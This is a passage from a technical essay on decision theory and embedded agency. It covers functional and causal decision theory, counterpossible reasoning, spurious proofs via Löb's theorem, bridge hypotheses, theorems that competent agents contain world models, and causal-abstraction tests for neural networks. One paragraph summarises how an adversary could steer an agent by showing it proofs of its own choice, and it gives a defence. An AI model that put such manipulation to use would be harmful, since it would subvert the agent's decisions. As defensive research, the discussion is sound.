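Functional decision theory also recommends smoking. The lesion contains no copy or model of the agent's reasoning, so changing that reasoning doesn't change the lesion, however strong the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a follower of causal decision theory would commit herself to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction was made, but would see no point in committing herself not to smoke. They also deny that Newcomb's predictor is like the alphabetical one, because Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose, not to how they choose it. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may bind herself to do something that would be irrational to choose later.

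Another case is harder for the causal theory. Death can predict perfectly whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1, the man can buy a random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. He values survival at $1,000,000. If he follows causal decision theory, he holds Death's location fixed while he compares the cities. By that reasoning, going to the city where Death is less likely to be gives him at least a 50% chance, so the coin isn't worth a dollar, even though he knows he will certainly die without it.

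The two sides needn't disagree about any physical experiment. If somebody seizes one twin's hand and makes her press "defect", only her choice changes. If somebody rewrites the program before copying it, both choices change. A single map of the two twins can answer both questions correctly. The dispute is about which of these experiments an agent's own choice resembles. (Whether it resembles an intervention at all is a further question, for which Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, seek a justification.)

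### What counts as a copy

Functional decision theory needs a diagram showing everything that depends on the output of the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such diagrams may be the theory's largest open problem. The variable they intervene on stands for a mathematical fact, namely what the procedure outputs. If the procedure returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, and there is no accepted method for working out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven conjectures, some of which must be false and therefore impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for embedded agents has to deal with impossible suppositions.

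In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain action in this situation, which might be true or false. That works well for Newcomb's problem, because being that kind of agent would have affected the forecast through ordinary causes. It is less clear that it helps with a twin who independently came to reason the same way, because supposing that she is a different kind of agent doesn't by itself make the twin different.

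Wentworth's diagrams suggest another approach, which is to change the output of a shared procedure by setting the output of every block that runs it. This doesn't require supposing anything impossible, since each block is a physical event that could have gone differently. But it does require a list of the blocks, which is easy to make only if the copies are identical sub-diagrams, as in the twin case. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to include two calculators of different designs, and a predictor who may reason about the agent without simulating her. These cases need not contain matching sub-diagrams, so finding the dependencies still requires deciding what counts as a copy.

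Wentworth tries to answer this in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* by asking when an agent map is valid. He requires the details that the map discards from one component to be independent of those it discards from another. Two stars whose flares happen to match don't violate this condition, but two agents with the same source code do, because the details of one carry information about the details of the other. Drawing the agent's boundary around only one of them therefore gives an invalid abstraction, while drawing it around both agents and their source code can avoid the problem.

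He acknowledges that it isn't clear why the agents should care about correlations between hidden details of their calculations, since the outcome of the game depends only on what they do. He suggests that an agent who doesn't yet know what she will do can learn something from such correlations, but he finds this answer unsatisfying. He also acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover agents who behave alike without having related code. He defers to Demski's view that what matters is whether their behaviour is correlated for a reason.

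Suppose both twins run a program that follows causal decision theory, so both defect. A map with a single agent who chooses for both wrongly predicts cooperation, while a map with two agents, each taking the other's choice as given, correctly predicts defection. If the twins follow functional decision theory instead, the single-agent map is right and the two-agent map is wrong. The twins share code in both cases, so shared code doesn't determine where to draw the box around an agent. Wentworth also requires that whatever is in the box actually maximise something. We can use this condition to find the right map of a given pair of twins, but not to decide which program to give them.

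List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, offer a broader idea of symmetry that could cover calculators of different designs. For them, a symmetry is a transformation that turns every possible history of a system into another possible history and preserves the probabilities. Examples from classical mechanics are moving everything a metre to the left and swapping two particles of equal mass. If we discard some of a system's details, any symmetry under shifts in time remains, and new symmetries may appear. They suggest that a description in terms of agents may therefore have symmetries that the physical level lacks. This might help explain why regularities involving beliefs and intentions are real, and not just a result of our ignorance of the physical details.

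List and Pivato don't work out an example, but the calculators provide one. Their circuits have different parts, so we can't exchange the states of one for those of the other. But if a map records only the sum each calculator receives and the answer it gives, swapping the two doesn't change the map's predictions, so they are copies at that level. The symmetry holds only for the questions the map covers. If the room goes dark, a solar-powered calculator stops and a battery-powered one keeps working. List and Pivato's definition also concerns which histories are possible and how probable they are, so it doesn't guarantee that interventions on the two calculators would have matching effects.

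### Finding the repetitions

When Wentworth proposed diagrams with symmetry, it was an open question how to learn them from data. He compared this kind of learning with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that treats a system as a black box and looks for short programs that reproduce its output. He thought a learner could do better by looking inside the system. For example, if a program answers requests over the internet, an investigator could open the physical server it runs on and measure some of the voltages inside. Even a few measurements might rule out many programs that would have given the same replies.

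Kosoy wasn't convinced that opening black boxes is a useful way to think about embedded agency. She would rely instead on incomplete models, which describe only some aspects of the world, and on proper handling of traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. Wentworth's replies dealt only with quantum physics. Her approach has a clear advantage for an agent too small to hold a true model of everything, because an incomplete model can still be true of the aspects it describes. Opening a box can also be a trap if the agent can't put it back together. But to know what would happen if one part of a machine were different, an agent needs some model of the parts.

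According to Wentworth, some existing methods for learning causal diagrams work only for very small systems or with very large amounts of data, while Bayesian methods can work with less data but sometimes need enormous amounts of computation. These methods generally don't take repetition into account. He suggested starting with a prior that favours diagrams with short descriptions, so that even an infinite diagram could have positive probability if it repeats. He left open whether such a method would be computable and what data it would need.

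Repetition should make learning easier once the learner knows where it occurs. If 1,000 blocks follow the same equation, a single run provides 1,000 observations of it. This matters most for systems we can't run twice. List and Pivato point out that anyone studying the whole economy or the universe has only one history to observe. They argue that we can infer laws from it only if the system is ergodic, meaning roughly that long-run frequencies within one history match the probabilities over all possible histories.

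Finding the repetition is harder, because parts that look alike may work differently. The three coins from the opening section always show the same face, but forcing one to show tails may or may not affect the others. A learner that treated them as three copies of the same mechanism would predict every toss correctly but would be wrong about the effects of some interventions.

In early 2020, Wentworth began building a software library for these diagrams. It treats a function call as an intervention, so f(3) calls a copy of its own block with n set to 2. Intervening therefore both builds the diagram and shows what would happen if part of it changed. He was using the library to try out methods of causal abstraction, but it starts from existing programs and doesn't learn them from data.

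## Naturalisation: the agent as part of its own model

A programmer who uses Wentworth's library to ask what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11 works from outside the program. She overrides a variable and is not one of the variables herself. The do-operator always acts from outside in this way, and its definition doesn't specify who replaces the equation or how they physically do it. An embedded agent cannot replace equations, because its actions, such as moving an arm or sending a signal, are events in the world with causes of their own. Naturalising the agent means describing it, its model and its actions as ordinary physical parts of the world. We then have to work out which of its actions count as interventions, and how it can compare the action it will take with those it won't.

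### Actions as transformations of the world

Existing causal frameworks rely on human experts to define the variables and perform the interventions. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, wants robots and other autonomous agents to learn causal models from their own experience, so his framework starts without either. The world has a set of states, and an action is a function a that turns each state into another, such as the state that results when a robot runs a certain policy for ten seconds. An abstract model has simpler states and its own function ω(a) for each action. With τ as the state map, the model is veridical, or true to the world, if for every state s

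τ(a(s)) = ω(a)(τ(s)).

This is the commuting condition again, but the territory no longer has to be a causal model with a list of allowed interventions. We are given only the actions an agent can physically take, and we have to find out which of them are interventions.

Cohen defines a variable as a function of the world's state, and a mechanism as a rule that predicts one variable from others and continues to hold under a range of actions. An action counts as a surgical intervention on a variable if it overrides that variable's mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms intact.

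Cohen uses dominoes as an example, and three are enough to apply the definition. Let B be 1 if a child is about to push the first domino, and let F1, F2 and F3 be 1 if the corresponding domino falls. Without interference, F1 = B, F2 = F1 and F3 = F2. The table shows what a robot can do.

| Robot's action | F1, F2, F3 if B = 0 | F1, F2, F3 if B = 1 | Rules broken | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
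| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | none | no intervention |
| Push domino 2 forwards | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | F2 = F1 | do(F2=1) |
| Hold domino 2 upright | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | F2 = F1 | do(F2=0) |
| Push domino 2 backwards onto domino 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | F1 = B and F3 = F2 | do(F1=1, F3=0) |

In the last row the robot touches only domino 2, and domino 2 falls, but the action is not an intervention on F2. The robot could discover this by trying both pushes and checking which rules still hold. It could also discover where its model stops being veridical. If somebody spaces the dominoes further apart than they are tall, a push that used to topple all three topples only one, and a model that records only which dominoes are standing cannot represent the change in spacing.

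The framework requires several possible actions from the same state. However, if s is the complete state of the world, it includes the robot's program and therefore the policy the robot is about to run. The laws of physics then give only one function, which maps s to what happens next. To find out what would have followed from another action, we have to intervene from outside, changing the robot's part of the state and holding the rest fixed. Cohen's definitions can classify a robot's actions once somebody has separated the robot from the dominoes, but the robot still needs a way to make that separation itself.

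### When other people's results apply to one's own choice

An agent usually learns from data about other people's actions as well as its own. Johnston and colleagues describe an author deciding whether to write a romance or a science fiction novel. She has a causal model, learned from many past books, in which romance sells better for authors with her record. In this model, do(Genre=romance) means that the bookseller classifies the book as romance. But the author can only try to write a romance novel, and she may be bad at it. She could also write an obvious science fiction novel designed to fool the bookseller's algorithm into classifying it as romance, but the model shouldn't be expected to predict how that book would sell.

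The novelist could treat her choice as an intervention if sales responded to genre and past record in the same way for every book, including hers, whatever she did. Johnston and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this assumption is equivalent to a symmetry in which, given enough data, other people's books are exactly as informative about her next book as her own books are. Even if she had written 999 novels, she would have to ignore how they sold. The assumption is plausible for light switches and computer functions, which engineers design to respond in the same way every time, but not for authors.

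Their alternative is to assume precedent, meaning that somebody has already done everything she might do, in every circumstance in which she might do it, and the data include the results. The data need not show who did what. Precedent alone is not enough to justify an intervention, so they combine it with an observed independence, as in their example of somebody who wants to live longer by controlling their weight.

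Suppose people lose weight by dieting or by surgery, and we don't know who did which. Among people who end up at the same weight, let d be the death rate of the dieters and s that of the surgery patients. Say that 90% of the people who consulted a dietician dieted and 10% had surgery, while 20% of those who consulted a surgeon dieted and 80% had surgery. The death rates in the two groups are then

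0.9d + 0.1s and 0.2d + 0.8s.

If these are equal in the data, then 0.7d = 0.7s, so d = s. The method of losing weight then affects the death rate only through weight, and a person considering either method can use the observed relation between weight and mortality. We learn nothing about amputation, which also reduces weight, because the data include no cases of it.

The inference fails if both groups chose the same mix of methods, because their death rates would then be equal whatever d and s were. It also fails if the surgeon's clients started out in worse health that exactly cancelled a benefit of surgery. Johnston and colleagues exclude such coincidences by assuming that separate causal mechanisms are not finely adjusted to one another. Real data also never show exact equality, and it can be hard to say which hidden factors would satisfy the assumptions. Johnston and colleagues suggest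 testing the principle by comparing observational data with experiments.

Throughout, the decision maker stands outside her own model, which assigns no probabilities to her options and doesn't cover how she chooses among them. Johnston and colleagues exclude her choice deliberately, arguing that somebody who already knew what she would choose would have no decision left to make. But an agent that can read its own program might know what it will choose and still have to make the decision.

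### Proving that ten dollars is worth nothing

Demski and Garrabrant show what can then go wrong with an example in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives. The world is a program that returns U = A. The agent is a program that has both its own source code and the world's. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

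Unexpectedly, the search may find a proof that favours $5. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", and suppose that P has a proof.

1. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because A = 5 and U = 5.
3. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and A is not 10.

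So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can work this out from the two programs. Löb's theorem (1955) states that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. P therefore has a proof, and given enough time, the agent finds it and takes $5.

P is true, and the agent has made no logical mistake. But P is true only because the agent takes $5, so we can't learn from it what would happen if the agent took $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking time doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps P true.

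The agent could instead search for any proof about both actions, shortest first, and take whichever action does better according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world, it finds the correct proof first and takes $10. But if we replace the world's program with a provably equivalent one that is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious proof grows very little, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

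Uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is only 95% sure it is facing this choice can still make the same argument conditional on facing it. Uncertainty about hardware can even produce a new error. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because it associates turning right with being damaged, and this expectation may be the only reason it turns left.

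Another remedy changes how the agent reacts to proofs about itself. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, if an agent is known to take any action it has proved it will take, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists for every action. An adversary could then show the agent the proof for whichever action it wants the agent to take. To prevent this, the agent must be willing to act against a proof of what it will do. For example, it takes $10 if it finds a proof that it won't. A sound proof system then can't contain such a proof, so the agent can't learn its choice in advance by logic alone.

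One can also weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge include the principle "if I know P, then P" for every statement P. If an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem then makes every P provable, including false ones. The paper proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this. They keep the agent's beliefs consistent, but consistency alone doesn't determine what would follow from an action the agent won't take.

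### Whether a causal map solves the problem

On a causal map with the equation U = A, do(A=5) gives $5 and do(A=10) gives $10, whatever the agent has proved about its own choice. The cosmic ray causes no trouble either, because do(turn right) does not require damaged circuits.

This works only if the agent has the right map. Three candidates agree about everything that happens to an agent that takes $5.

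| Rule for the payout | Payout when the agent takes $5 | Payout under do(A=10) |
|---|---|---|
| U = A | $5 | $10 |
| U = 5, whatever A is | $5 | $5 |
| U = 5 if A = 5, and 0 if A = 10 | $5 | $0 |

An agent that always takes $5 never sees evidence against the third row, which expresses the spurious proof as a map. Logic can't distinguish the rows either, because once the agent has proved that A = 5, it can prove that all three rules return the same amount. A causal map therefore has to specify which parts of the world depend on A, beyond the provable facts about the outcome.

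In the puzzle, the agent could read this from the world's program, because that program calls the agent's, but nobody has the world's program in real life. Demski and Garrabrant note that we find the right answer obvious because we see the problem from outside, as a world with a hole into which we can put different agents. Separating the agent from the world in this way is most of the problem, and the agent can't observe the result from inside the world.

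With a causal map, the difficulty is therefore justifying an arrow rather than evaluating an "if" statement. This is progress, because evidence can support an arrow. For example, the agent may have seen other people take ten-dollar bills and keep the money, which is the kind of precedent Johnston and colleagues have in mind.

The agent can also collect evidence by experimenting on itself. Under epsilon-exploration, it occasionally takes a random action that it can't predict, so it would soon take the $10 and learn what happens. But Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where this gives the wrong answer. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but she wouldn't get the job if her policy were to steal. Exploration shows her the effect of changing one act without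 changing her program. An ordinary decision to steal would come from the program the interviewer has already read, so, as with copies of an agent, she has to know which variable her choice sets.

### Finding one's own inputs on the map

Suppose a robot receives a stream of bits from a camera, and its model of the world describes the objects in a room. The robot can't use the model to predict the bits until it adds a bridge hypothesis, which is a claim such as "my next input is 1 if the voltage on this wire is above 2 volts". It needs another bridge hypothesis to link its outputs to the motors. Demski and Garrabrant call the wider task of fitting the agent's model of itself into its model of the world naturalised induction, and list it as an open problem.

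AIXI avoids the problem by assuming a fixed channel between itself and its environment. A program it considers may simulate a whole physical world and take AIXI's inputs from a simulated wire, but that world never includes AIXI's own reasoning. AIXI therefore can't consider that a falling anvil might end its reasoning.

Nate Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), restates the task without the channel. The agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it, then achieve goals in that universe. This assumes a prior over such universes and some way to tell which part of each universe is the agent and where its data arrive. Soares describes the difficulties of making this precise but doesn't claim to solve them.

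Bridge hypotheses also affect which theory an agent believes. Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L. One theory uses 1,000 bits to describe the physical laws and 200 bits for the bridge, which locates the camera wire. A rival theory with equally long laws and a bridge 20 bits shorter would start with about a million times the weight, although the length of the bridge has little to do with whether the laws are true.

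Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is designed to work without separate bridge rules. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. Each hypothesis covers both physical facts and the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's physical state would have been impossible had the program's output been different. The agent locates itself by finding where the world runs the agent's source code.

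In exchange, the agent must know its source code. Its hypotheses must also relate physical states to outputs that a program doesn't actually produce, the same kind of impossible supposition that functional decision theory needs. Its preferences must satisfy a monotonicity condition, under which running an additional program can never make things worse, and this seems to rule out wanting some experience not to occur. Soares's version has the agent learn the bridge, while Kosoy's derives it from assumptions about which programs affect physics.

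### Why competent agents must have a map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent might not need to represent it. An opposing tradition goes back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises the theorem as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Two recent theorems make versions of this claim precise for decision-making agents.

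*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility. The environment's variables have finitely many values, and the decision affects the utility directly, not through any of these variables. The best decision must depend on the environment. The agent must also choose well after every local intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

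An optimal agent's choices provably determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility. For example, suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of rain. Suppose we force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, and tell the forecaster q. Rain then has probability q + (1 − q)p, and the forecaster should switch to predicting rain when this passes 1/2. If the switch happens at q = 0.375, then p = 0.2. Now suppose we first force the sky to be cloudy, and the switch moves to q = 1/6. The probability of rain under this intervention is 0.4. The forecaster's choices alone have given us both probabilities and shown that the causal diagram has an arrow from clouds to rain.

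An agent's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best choice. When regret is small, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to it. A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch when the probability of rain is anywhere from 0.475 to 0.525, so a switch at q = 0.375 shows only that p is between 0.16 and 0.24. Weak arrows may be impossible to detect. The theorem also has exceptions in finely tuned environments, for example if a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret. Richens and Everitt measured the errors in the recovered diagrams and probabilities at different levels of regret, using 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables.

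In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal and a history as input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

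The policy then determines a model of the environment. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| P | Steps n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But in the last row the error can be as large as twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

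The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an action works 30% of the time, and the agent must choose to aim for one of two outcomes over 100 attempts, "it works at most k times" or "it works more than k times". As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second outcome to the first at around k = 30, which reveals the probability. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have a model, because its choices reveal only which action is more likely to reach the goal, not how likely. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

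In both theorems, "having a model" means that an outsider can compute one from the agent's choices. A large table listing the right action for every goal would qualify, even though no part of it looks like a model. An agent could have the information and be unable to use it for anything except choosing those actions.

Both theorems also assume a boundary between agent and environment. In the first, the decision is a separate variable that interventions never act on and that has no effect on the environment, so the agent only bets on outcomes it can't influence. In the second, the agent can change the world, but its policy is a fixed function outside the world's states. Every state can be reached from every other, so the agent's actions can't destroy it or put a goal permanently out of reach. An embedded agent that saw the whole state would also have to see itself. The theorems therefore support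 the claim that competence requires a model of the environment, but not that this model must include the agent.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions but keeps the boundary. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the first theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that are not told which environment they are in and so must keep the relevant information in memory.

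### Modelling the agent and environment together

A model can also cover the agent. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model by what they take as input and what they predict:

- An environment model takes future actions and predicts observations.
- An agent model takes future observations and predicts actions.
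- A joint model takes no input and predicts the actions and observations that the two will actually produce together.

In each case, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. The two theorems above recover models of the first kind. The joint model draws on the idea of embedded agency, since it also predicts the agent's behaviour.

The three models can differ greatly in size. In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 replaces it with a fresh coin toss, action 1 leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If each reading is right 90% of the time, a reading of 1 after a fresh toss makes the agent 90% sure that the bit is 1. A second reading of 1 makes it 98.8% sure, and a third 99.9%. Since the bit can stay in place indefinitely, the environment model needs infinitely many states. But if the agent is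 a simple controller that leaves the bit alone once or twice after each toss and then tosses again, the joint model needs only five states, because long runs of readings of the same bit never occur.

A small agent could therefore store an exact joint model of itself and its surroundings even if it couldn't store an exact model of the surroundings alone. The joint model is smaller because it leaves out actions the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines a restricted environment model, which predicts observations only for actions the agent might take. For any other action, it returns a failure symbol and keeps returning it from then on. In the example, this model has six states, including the failure state.

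The joint model doesn't remove the boundary, because it takes the sets of actions and observations as given. Someone must already have decided which physical events count as actions and which as observations. The model also cannot represent an intervention. If an agent always takes the five-dollar bill, the restricted model returns the failure symbol for taking the ten. That is better than the spurious proof's $0, but an agent that wants the $10 needs a model that covers actions it has never taken.

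## Whether faithful maps are too easy to find

Proving that every competent agent contains a model of its environment would mean little if we could find the same model in a rock. Every definition of faithfulness leaves some freedom in choosing the state map τ, and with enough freedom, any model might count as faithful to any system. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A theorem from 2025 establishes something close to this for neural networks.

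### Seven minutes of a rock

A finite automaton has finitely many states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice. Let s1 cover the states it passes through in the first minute, s2 those in the second, and so on up to s7. If τ translates s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A and the others as B, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. A different τ matches the rock to an automaton that moves from A to B and stays there.

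| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Automaton that stays at B | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

To fill in either of the last two rows, we have to run the automaton ourselves and write down its states. The rock contributes only seven different states to attach them to. At 12:07 it enters an eighth, which τ doesn't cover, and to continue the match we have to work out the automaton's next state and label the rock's new state with it. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that by the same method a list of whole numbers implements any computation, with the number N standing for step N.

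Chalmers doubts that anybody can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states to rule out "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7". He objects instead that the match holds for only one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from A to B however it came to be in A, but if somebody had put it in the sun at 12:03, it might have entered a state that τ doesn't cover. An automaton may also have states that it never visits in a given run, and Putnam's τ gives these no physical counterpart. In the terms used for causal maps, the rock satisfies the commuting condition only because the only intervention allowed is to do nothing.

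Some philosophers think counterfactuals shouldn't matter here. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the sequence of states the program goes through. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. The dispute is about whether a mind could depend on what would have happened in runs that never took place. A map for planning clearly does depend on this, because a planner compares several actions and takes only one.

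### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Requiring counterfactuals excludes less than one might hope. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps through 1, 2, 3 and so on whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. For the alternating automaton, we can label the clock's successive readings A, B, A, B if the dial is at 1, and B, A, B, A if it is at 2. The next state then has the right label for every dial setting and clock reading. Chalmers proves that a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Both parts are easy to find, and even a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

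If the automaton has inputs, its next state depends on what it receives, and a clock can no longer implement it. A system that records all its inputs can, provided its outputs are right. We label each possible record with the state the automaton would be in after receiving those inputs. Chalmers describes a machine that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that outputs 0 without any testing also implements this machine, once we add an input record and a dial.

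Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure. He proposes automata whose states are lists of components, with each component in a separate physical region. Every combination of component states must lead to the right next state, including combinations drawn from different histories. An ordinary input record fails this test. When two regions hold records of different histories, each region's next state depends only on its own record, but the automaton's rule usually requires it to depend on both.

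Chalmers knows of one kind of false implementation that still passes, in which every region copies the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. No realistic system could do this, but he still thinks a good definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition. He leaves the details open.

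### Copying part of one run into another

We can recombine the parts of an artificial neural network at will, unlike the parts of a rock. The network consists of layers of units, each holding a number computed from the layer before, and a researcher can read or overwrite any of these numbers. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat an algorithm as a high-level causal model and ask whether a network implements it. A common test uses interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had with a different input.

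Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an alignment, the name in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) for the grouping behind a constructive abstraction. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of the network's variables.
2. Choose two inputs, here (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7).
3. Run the algorithm on the first input, but replace S with its value from the second, which is 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
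4. Run the network on the first input, but copy the group aligned with S from its run on the second. Then check whether the output is also 12.

Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the two outputs agree. The table shows three networks with two hidden units each. P and Q add their hidden units to get the output, and R subtracts the second from the first. All three add a, b and c correctly.

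| Network | Hidden units | Copied from the second run | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a + b, and c | first unit | 12 |
| Q | a, and b + c | first unit | 9 |
| Q | a, and b + c | second unit | 13 |
| R | a + b + 2c, and c | first unit | 20 |
| R | a + b + 2c, and c | first unit minus twice the second | 12 |

P implements the algorithm and Q doesn't. S can't be recovered from Q's hidden layer under any alignment, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce the hidden values 1 and 5, although a + b is 3 for one and 4 for the other. In R, no single unit contains S, but the first unit minus twice the second is a + b. We can redescribe the layer in terms of a + b and c, copy the value of a + b from the second run, and convert back. The first unit becomes 9 + 2 × 3 = 15, and the output is 15 − 3 = 12.

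Geiger and colleagues allow such redescriptions, which they call translations, as long as they lose no information. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They consider this step essential for trained networks, which usually spread information over many units. In earlier work, researchers studied a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The researchers couldn't find this algorithm in the network by grouping units, but they found it after rotating the space of a hidden layer's values.

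### An alignment that does the multiplication

Rotations are simple, but the definition permits any translation that we can reverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this permits too much. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm for the task passes every interchange test under some alignment, provided that:

- it is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for sentences;
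- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.

Network Q violates the second of these conditions. To see how the proof works when they hold, suppose a network has three hidden units that copy the inputs a, b and c, all whole numbers, and an output that adds them. An odd algorithm for the same task computes the product T = a × b and then outputs T + (a + b + c − ab), although nothing in the network multiplies. If we copy T from the input (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 20 + (6 − 2) = 24, and the network has to output 24 too.

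We can make it match by translating the hidden layer into three new coordinates, each of which encodes the entire input. One such code is 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, which is 2,250 for (1, 2, 3) and 303,750,000 for (4, 5, 7). Since each code has only one factorisation, we can recover the inputs from any coordinate. We assign the first coordinate to T. Copying it from the second run gives the combination

(303,750,000, 2,250, 2,250).

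This combination never occurs without an intervention, so we are free to decide which hidden state it translates back to. We work out that the answer should be 24 and choose any unused hidden state whose units add up to 24, such as (8.5, 7.5, 8). The network adds these numbers and outputs 24. Other combinations get other unused states, and there are always enough of them because the units can hold any real number. (Real computers have limited precision, which the proof ignores.)

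The network did only the addition. Whoever built the alignment multiplied 4 by 5, just as whoever labelled the rock's states had to run the automaton. But this alignment gives the right result for every interchange intervention, so Chalmers's point about counterfactuals doesn't rule it out.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody could learn such an alignment from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment and measured their accuracy on cases not used in training. The simplest kind uses the network's own units, the second uses a linear translation, and the third uses a non-linear translation computed by another neural network.

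They first used the task of comparing two pairs, with each object represented by four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units each and solved the task more than 99% of the time. For the algorithm that checks each pair separately, linear alignments did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear alignments were nearly perfect in every layer, so whether the network appears to keep the two comparisons apart in the third layer depends on the kind of alignment. Non-linear alignments also reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

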